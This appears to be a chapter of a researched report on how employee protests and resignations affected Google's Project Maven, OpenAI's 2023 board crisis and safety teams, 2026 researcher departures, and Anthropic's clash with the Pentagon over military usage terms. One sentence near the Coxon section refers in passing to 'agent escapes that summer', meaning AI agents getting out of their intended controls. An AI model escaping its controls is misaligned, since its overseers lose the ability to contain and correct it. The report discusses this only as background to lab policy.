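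Nine engineers in Google's cloud division had already declined to build an "air gap," a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for some classified contracts. After hearing their objections, the company's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, said the feature would be postponed, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Current and former employees told Bloomberg that this boycott helped set off the larger protest. As far as the report shows, the nine kept their jobs. Bloomberg noted that the feature wasn't very difficult, so Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

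The objectors next wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." About a hundred people signed the letter on the first night, and a thousand more signed over the next day. At a company meeting, a woman said that she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had besides the question period. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that their voice was being allowed to ask, and that few companies would permit it. Kim thought the answer helped the campaign, which gained another five or six hundred signatures that day.

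Employees then divided up the work. Some kept a list of colleagues who had resigned, some followed the press coverage, and others made sure that every company meeting included questions about Maven. One group posted jokes about it on an internal site, and managers began using the jokes to gauge how unhappy people were. Fortune (2018) reports that in April Greene apologized for signing the contract before Google had ethical principles for such work, and promised that the company would take on no similar work until it did. But that same week a Pentagon official described Maven as a "pathfinder" for further projects, which contradicted what Kim says employees had heard from their managers. An employee of 13 years told the executives she no longer trusted them.

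By mid-May about 4,000 people had signed, roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff, and about a dozen had resigned. Those who resigned told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that they objected to the project's ethics and to the company's secrecy (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity also mattered to some of them (Privacy International, *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*). One said they had realized "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" (Common Dreams, 2018, *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract*).

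### Google lets the contract lapse

On June 1, 2018, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. The existing contract would run until March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Kim was astonished, because the campaign had gone on for months with little visible progress and some supporters were losing heart.

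Google published its AI principles on June 7. It promised not to pursue technologies "likely to cause overall harm", weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also promised to continue other work with governments and militaries. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another project like Maven. The principles left Google to judge what counted as harm, and the company could rewrite them at any time. In 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance.

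In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and it disliked the plan to give the whole contract to one company, according to Fortune (2018). But Google also lacked the high-level security certification that Amazon and Microsoft already had, so it may have had little chance of winning. JEDI is therefore weaker evidence of employees' influence than Maven.

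### What changed Google's mind

At the June meeting, Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to sources quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). "Backlash" could mean the petition, the resignations or the newspaper stories, and Google never published a fuller explanation.

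The dozen resignations cannot have mattered much as a loss of labor, since Google had about 80,000 employees. If replacing an ordinary engineer cost $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, losing 12 people would cost $12 million. That is close to Google's $15 million from the contract but far below the $250 million a year that the sales team hoped for. Managers may have worried more about who would leave next. Losses would reach $250 million if 250 people quit, which is one in 16 of those who signed the letter. Greene could not have known how many signers were prepared to quit. Google hoped to head off a rebellion by employees, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. That is consistent with a fear of either mass resignations or more refusals like the one over the air gap.

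There is better evidence that executives feared bad publicity. In September 2017, months before most employees had heard of Maven, Google Cloud's chief scientist, Fei-Fei Li, warned colleagues by email that the contract was "red meat to the media." She worried about damage to the company's image as a maker of humane AI. After the decision, Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She had delayed correcting it because she feared the correction would leak and lead to more press coverage.

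Publicity and protest reinforced each other, and the resignations probably helped most by adding to both, because they showed reporters and colleagues that some people were willing to give up a well-paid job over the contract. The Intercept published the leaked emails on May 31, only a day before Greene's announcement. Google may already have made up its mind by then, because it had been drafting its principles since at least April.

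The signers warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent," as quoted in BGR's *Google Employees Urge The Company To Get Out Of The Business*. This was a plausible threat in 2018, when technology companies were competing hard for AI researchers. In May, more than 90 academics published a letter supporting the employees, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The number of academics who signed later passed 1,000, and many of them taught the students Google wanted to hire. Kim believed that the letter put particular pressure on Li, who was also a professor at Stanford. But no executive is on record saying that the company had lost recruits or expected to.

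The contract's small size also made it easier to give up. Google's parent company had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, so $15 million was roughly an hour's worth. Even $250 million a year would have been less than a quarter of 1 percent of that revenue. If Maven had already been earning that much and employing hundreds of people, managers might have tried harder to outlast the protest. But Google also gave up the early lead the contract offered in a much larger market, and Greene had made government contracts central to her strategy.

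The evidence suggests that Google didn't renew the contract because it feared further damage to its reputation and its relations with staff. The petition and the press coverage probably mattered more than the departures, though a dozen resignations made the petition harder to dismiss. This was a success for voice, with some help from exit. The evidence doesn't show that Google would have kept the contract if nobody had quit.

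### The work that continued

Google's staff had asked the company to cancel the contract, but it did not, and it worked on Maven for another nine months. According to The Intercept, Google had not promised to give up other military AI contracts at the time of the announcement.

Other companies were ready to replace Google. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had competed for the original work, PBS News Hour reported, and Amazon's cloud service was already running some of Maven's computing. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told employees that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's AI work on Maven. A leaked email obtained by The Intercept showed that Google would still sell the new contractor ordinary cloud computing for part of the work, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker added that Google was exploring military work in areas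 such as cybersecurity, training and health care.

The data company Palantir later became Maven's main software supplier, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million to expand the system. So the protest changed what Google did but seems to have had little lasting effect on what the Pentagon could buy. Employees who objected to taking part in drone warfare could count that as a success, but those who wanted less drone warfare overall achieved little beyond whatever delay the change of contractor caused.

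Kim often heard the argument that someone else would build the system if Google didn't, and replied that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others. There was some sign of this. Employees of Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed a petition asking the industry to refuse Pentagon work, and in June 2018 Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive to criticize the company's facial recognition program. But neither Amazon nor Microsoft withdrew from the JEDI competition. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, though the Pentagon canceled it two years later.

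The protest also made Google's managers more guarded. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that after making a concession, the company closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network that objectors had used to tell colleagues about the project.

### Whether Google's staff had better employers to join

A cloud engineer who didn't want to work for a military supplier would have been no better off at Google's closest rivals, the other large cloud companies. The New York Times, quoted in NextDraft's *Armed Force Quit*, reported that Amazon and Microsoft had "aggressively pursued Pentagon contracts without pushback from their employees." Google's managers could have said in 2018, as they did in 2026, that everyone else was doing it. The signers had anticipated this argument and wrote that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation didn't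 make the project any less risky for Google.

Changing jobs to avoid military work was still fairly easy in 2018, even though the companies competing for Maven behaved much alike. A cloud engineer could go to one of the thousands of firms that made games, shopping sites or business software and had no military contracts. Most of them would have been glad to hire someone from Google. AI researchers had fewer choices, but they could go to a university, to Facebook's research laboratory or to OpenAI, which was then a small nonprofit. The woman who left the Defense Department had found refuge at Google itself.

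This makes Maven an awkward precedent for labs that have all accepted the same terms. The staff succeeded although Google's direct rivals wanted the same contract, which suggests that a protest can work even when direct competitors are no better. But those rivals were only a small part of the market for software engineers, and Google had more to lose than they did from being known as a military contractor. It had recruited people for years under the motto "Don't be evil." Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined in 2011 and resigned in April 2018, told Bloomberg that employees had once felt their leaders really listened to them. Maven could disappoint someone who had chosen Google for that reason, but not an Amazon engineer who had never expected anything different.

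## The departures from OpenAI and what followed

Google lost only about a dozen people over Project Maven. OpenAI has lost many more, including the founders of its closest competitor, to disputes about how to develop AI. In November 2023 nearly all of its staff threatened to leave. They prevailed within days, but against a board that was trying to restrain the company's chief executive.

### The group that founded Anthropic

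Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues. They included his sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy; Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the GPT-3 language model; and Jack Clark, the policy director. OpenAI announced the departures in friendly terms and said it expected the group's new project to focus more on research and less on products.

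The group had few existing employers to choose from. DeepMind was the only other lab with similar ambitions, and it belonged to Google. But they had just built one of the world's most capable language models, so investors were willing to back them as a team. By May 2021 Anthropic had raised $124 million. The founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit.

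They don't seem to have given OpenAI an ultimatum. Amodei has since denied that they left over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. OpenAI could hardly have met that objection by changing a policy, and there is little sign that it tried. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and it kept building larger models.

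Anthropic behaved differently at first. It trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. A year later, Claude 3 beat OpenAI's best model on many standard tests, which upset people who had understood that Anthropic would not push the technology forward. By then Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

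Critics argue that no safety research at Anthropic has been valuable enough to justify the extra competition. Judging this requires knowing what the founders would have done otherwise. Several of them had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so if they had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster and had no serious rival for some time. Their departure probably changed other researchers' options more than it changed OpenAI's behavior. Safety staff who lost faith in OpenAI could now move to a lab they considered more careful, and many did in 2024.

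### The threat to follow Altman to Microsoft

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. Formally, the board could dismiss the chief executive whenever it thought the mission required it.

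By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his ally Greg Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees then signed a letter telling the board that they might follow the two men unless all the directors resigned and Altman returned. Nolan (2025) recounts in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Altman was back five days after his dismissal, following pressure from staff and investors.

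The threat was credible mainly because the signers had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and one of its executives publicly offered to match their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a license to much of its technology, so teams could have resumed their work quickly. Staying looked riskier, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman stayed away.

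Because nearly everyone signed, the employees overcame the usual problem of acting together. An employee who left with 700 colleagues would have kept the same team, the same manager and roughly the same job. Some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft, and some said they had felt pressure to sign. The board could not tell how many were bluffing, but even if half were, OpenAI would have lost more than 350 people.

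The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft did not depend on Microsoft behaving better than OpenAI. They wanted to keep their leader, their colleagues and the value of their shares, and Microsoft could offer at least the first two and compensate them for the third. Similar terms at rival employers weaken a threat to quit over an employer's conduct, but they would not have weakened this threat.

The staff's plan to move to Microsoft also explains why a board with no duty to investors gave in. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of having said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. If the employees had been about to scatter, a board worried about reckless development might have accepted the loss. But they were going to continue the same research together at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. If the directors had held firm, they would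 have lost both the staff and any control over the staff's work.

In return, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, one of the directors who had voted for the firing stayed, and OpenAI agreed to an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the firing had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

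Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it, so the dispute mattered for safety even if no particular product was at issue. The staff's threat to quit ended the board's attempt to enforce its oversight. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the company, told Goldman that this had "sealed the deal" for him. Any later board would know that it could fire the chief executive only if the staff would accept the decision.

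The signers had reason to be angry, though. The directors had dismissed a popular leader with almost no explanation, and many employees concluded that the board was incompetent. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman but signed the letter three days later. Leike also called publicly for the board to resign. Both men left OpenAI within six months.

This is the clearest case in the history of AI labs of an employer changing its decision because people might leave. But that decision was an attempt at oversight. People who threaten to quit do so to get what they want, and most of OpenAI's staff wanted the company to carry on as before.

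### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Researchers need computing power to test ideas on large models, and this promise was the company's most concrete commitment to safety research to date.

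Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures on May 14, 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, and made no public demand. Leike was much blunter, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and safety. Fortune then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20 percent.

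OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the announcements. According to Goldman, some of its members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so the research did not stop entirely. But the researchers no longer had a team with its own leaders and its own claim on computing power. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had taken over its alignment work after Leike left. Schulman moved to Anthropic.

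Most of these people had good alternatives. Anthropic was hiring, and Sutskever could raise enough money to start a company. The bargaining model suggests that OpenAI should therefore have tried to keep them, at least if it valued their work more than the computing power they wanted. It apparently did not. OpenAI seems to have found it easier to lose safety researchers than the 700 people who had threatened to leave in November. The researchers also left a few at a time, without making a joint demand.

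Some of their objections were also hard to satisfy. Kokotajlo complained to Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk, and the company might have been able to fix that. But one former OpenAI researcher has said that the main reason for leaving was that the company's leaders seemed untrustworthy, not its safety policies, since it is hard to know which policies are right. Regaining the trust of someone who has stopped believing a lab's promises is harder than giving a researcher more computing power.

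OpenAI did make some concessions in 2024. It withdrew the exit agreements that had kept former employees quiet. In late May it created a board committee on safety and security, with Altman as a member. He left in September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August, became chair. The committee can delay a model's release. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI to keep the committee's powers as a condition of letting it restructure, so the company can no longer abolish them at will.

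The company also revised its promise about computing power. In July 2024 several senators asked whether OpenAI would honor it, and Altman replied publicly that the company would devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This was more generous in one respect, because 20 percent of the 2023 total would be only 2 percent of the new total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. But "safety efforts" can include routine work such as filtering harmful requests, so the new promise did not guarantee any computing power for research on controlling more advanced systems.

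The timing suggests the departures helped cause these changes, especially the committee, which OpenAI announced two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left. The gains were modest compared with what the staff had won in November. OpenAI did not restore the team or give Leike what he had asked for, and it kept releasing more capable models.

### Leaving without joining a rival

Steven Adler, who had led safety work on several OpenAI products, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company late in 2024. He thought no lab had solved alignment, and that competition made a solution less likely. "Today, it seems like we're stuck in a really bad equilibrium," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan. An equilibrium, in economics, is a situation that nobody can improve by acting alone. Adler thought that even a lab that wanted to be careful would have to hurry if others cut corners. He wanted labs to be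 candid about the regulation needed to stop the race, and did not ask OpenAI to slow down by itself.

Adler and three researchers who resigned publicly in 2026 had different complaints, but none of them left for a rival lab.

| Researcher | Lab they left | Main objection | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | The race to build AGI | Independent writing on AI safety |
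| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Writing and academic research |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | No specific complaint | Plans to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to self-improving AI | Leaving the industry |

The bargaining model predicts this pattern when labs' terms converge. But people who plan to join a competitor have good reason to leave quietly, so public resignations are not a representative sample of departures. SignalFire's figures show that many OpenAI engineers were still moving to Anthropic in 2025.

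Hitzig's case was about advertising and had little to do with losing control of AI. In Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, she objects that people had told ChatGPT private things they would never tell an advertiser. OpenAI had promised to label ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but she expected ad revenue to give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. The labs still differed on this issue, so she could have moved to Anthropic, which had just advertised its chatbot as free of ads.

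Sharma was much vaguer. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say what Anthropic had done wrong or what it would have had to do differently to keep him. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his work, and pointed out that he had led a research team, not its safeguards as a whole.

Two co-founders of xAI left in the same week, and news reports described a wave of departures. Tech Brew called their farewells amicable, and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out in a reorganization. With no stated objection to the company's conduct, their departures are ordinary turnover. Counting them as protests would make dissent at the labs look more common than it was.

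### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon was a 27-year-old specialist in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had helped make models more capable, while most of the earlier objectors had worked on safety or policy. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic.

His complaint differed between the two companies. At OpenAI, he wrote, staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," whereas Anthropic's staff raced because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, and that what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify continuing to race.

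Coxon therefore had no broken rule to report and no single policy he wanted Anthropic to reverse. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon didn't call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the labs, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Nolan, he also urged other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" or "call for different conditions."

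Several colleagues who had not resigned then agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to worry more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

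Their support made the warning much harder to dismiss as the view of someone who had been at Anthropic for four months. It doesn't confirm the estimate, because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, not a measurement. But it does show that people who were alarmed about extinction could still choose to stay, since Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether to keep working at the lab.

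Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree," as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that he also called AI's rapid growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down." But in an essay published that weekend, he wrote that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should control the response.

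A lab can agree with a critic about a problem without doing what the critic wants. Anthropic later delayed training its next model. Coxon's resignation may have made that delay easier to defend to investors and staff, but the agent escapes that summer had already given the company a reason to slow down.

### Whether OpenAI closed more safety teams

Reports in 2026 described several closures and mergers among the teams that remained at OpenAI after the safety departures, though OpenAI disputes one of the most important. If the departures had made the company more cautious, one might have expected it to protect those teams.

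The best-documented closure came in February, when OpenAI ended its seven-person mission alignment team. Since 2024, the team had worked on keeping the company true to its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was wrapping up and that he would become "chief futurist," according to Tech Brew. The team was small and had a broad brief, so its closure is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

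In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, prepared to leave as the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as one of many safety departures and team closures. The merger could help if it brought safety researchers into decisions about new models earlier, but it could also leave them reporting to a manager whose main task is to deliver those models on time.

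The most serious report concerned the preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, repeated the claim on August 17, before OpenAI had answered it. OpenAI then said the team still existed, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, updated an earlier story to include the denial. The closure is unproven, and both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI moved some of the staff elsewhere and kept the rest under the team's name.

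The organization chart matters less than what the people on it can do. An outside auditor could find out whether the same number of people still assess catastrophic risks, whether they have as much computing power and time as before, and whether they can still delay a release over a product manager's objections. A former employee could describe this only up to the day they left.

OpenAI has also fired some internal critics. In January it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false," CNN reported. The three safety researchers it fired in October for what it called a "breach of trust" had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires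 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI may have had good grounds in both cases, but colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that complaining is dangerous.

### Changing the labs or informing outsiders

Resignations arguably changed very little inside the labs during these years. OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic and then nearly half of its AGI safety staff, and each time it reorganized and kept going. It gave way quickly in November 2023, when almost all of its employees threatened to leave. The safety staff who left later could slow some research by leaving but could not stop a product.

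This reading fits most of the evidence, but it leaves out the changes of 2024. It also ignores what the labs would have done if nobody had left. OpenAI might have given safety research even less computing power, or never created a board committee that could delay a release. Those who stayed might also have gained some bargaining power because managers wanted to avoid another embarrassing exit. Outsiders would find such effects hard to see.

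On the other reading, resignations worked mainly by informing the public and lawmakers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, according to Lichtenberg. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely about the industry (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He also said that he saw about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

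Kokotajlo's resignation had most of its effect through his work over the following several years, rather than through what OpenAI did in the month after he left. In April 2025 his nonprofit published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an AI race. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. An employee could not easily have published such a forecast about their own company.

Coxon's resignation had a much faster political effect. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency." The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators who hold opposing views on AI to back the same bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher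 Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on October 5, alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders had been working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, and public hostility to data centers had already made AI an issue in the November elections. The Trump administration was resisting restraints, and in the week before the resignation it won support from all the Group of 20 countries for guidelines that favored lighter regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The White House announced a safety accord with AI companies three weeks after Coxon's post, but its terms were voluntary. By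 early December, Congress had not passed any of the main bills to regulate frontier AI.

It is also unclear how much outsiders learned. Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what AI leaders believed. Skeptics suspected a publicity campaign because the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him minutes before his post, but paddo considers this an ordinary press arrangement for someone leaving with a message. A planned announcement can still be honest, and it may need good timing to be noticed.

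Leike and Kokotajlo had revealed more specific facts in 2024. Leike's complaint about computing power led reporters to investigate OpenAI's 20 percent promise, and senators then asked the company about it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement helped expose terms that OpenAI dropped within a week. In both cases OpenAI responded to a claim that outsiders could check. Sharma's general warning contained no specific claim for outsiders to check or for Anthropic to answer.

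The second reading therefore has more support, at least for the departures since 2024. But informing outsiders is a slower and less certain check than withholding labor. Lawmakers may lose interest in a general warning before they pass anything, though a specific disclosure can embarrass a company into changing a policy within days.

Warnings from former employees also depend on current employees to confirm them. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months, and their old employer can call them uninformed or bitter. Hubinger, Marks and Benton could confirm Coxon's account because they still worked at Anthropic, and the company did not silence them. The researchers OpenAI fired in October said their dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are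 right, colleagues who agree with the next person to resign from OpenAI may not say so publicly.

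## The Pentagon's 2026 contract terms and the researchers who resisted them

The labs' military terms converged in under four months because one customer, the Pentagon, demanded it. Their safety frameworks had taken several years to converge, through imitation and shared pledges. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. By May 1, eight companies had agreed to supply its classified networks. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. Researchers at Google campaigned unsuccessfully against the company's deal, and several have since resigned.

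### One customer's standard terms

In a 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth ordered the military to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A usage policy is a company's list of things customers may not do with its model. Under "any lawful use" terms, the military has to obey the law but not the supplier's list.

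Because the order covered every AI contract, no lab could expect to get better terms than its rivals by bargaining harder. The strategy also made each lab easier to replace. Hegseth told program managers to build systems whose parts they could swap quickly, without the main contractor's help. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, it said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," or dependence on one supplier.

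A lab facing the Pentagon was therefore in much the same position as a researcher facing a lab. In the exit and voice model, the stronger party concedes only if it values the other more than the point in dispute. The Pentagon had several capable AI models available, so it could do without any one of them.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had supplied American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

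In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow that too. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on improving them.

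Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Common Dreams noted that week that xAI had already signed and Google was reportedly close to a deal. Hegseth was using rivals' willingness to accept the terms as a reason for Anthropic to accept them. Google's managers later made the same argument to their own staff.

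Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally made the designation in early March.

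The government normally reserves the supply-chain label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage, and Amodei said it had never applied the label to an American company before. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Two courts disagree

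Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which the company had to challenge in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here," which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. The Pentagon could choose any supplier, she wrote, but could not impose sweeping penalties on one for its views. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

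The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

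Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling affects staff at every lab that sells to the military, because persuading managers to refuse a term could now expose the company to a penalty.

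On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

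The surviving designation has roughly the effect MeriTalk described after earlier split rulings in April. Anthropic can't win Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, and defense contractors can use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and said its contract protected them, although some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Google signed in late April. On May 1 the Pentagon named seven companies that would supply its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. It added Oracle later that day, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. In July the Office of Senator Warren questioned the agreements in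 its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), citing the risk of misuse and the lack of information for Congress and the public.

Google's and OpenAI's terms are similar but not identical. Google's contract states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said that Google must also remove any technical safeguard in its models that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and no duty to remove safeguards. But OpenAI had published less of its contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

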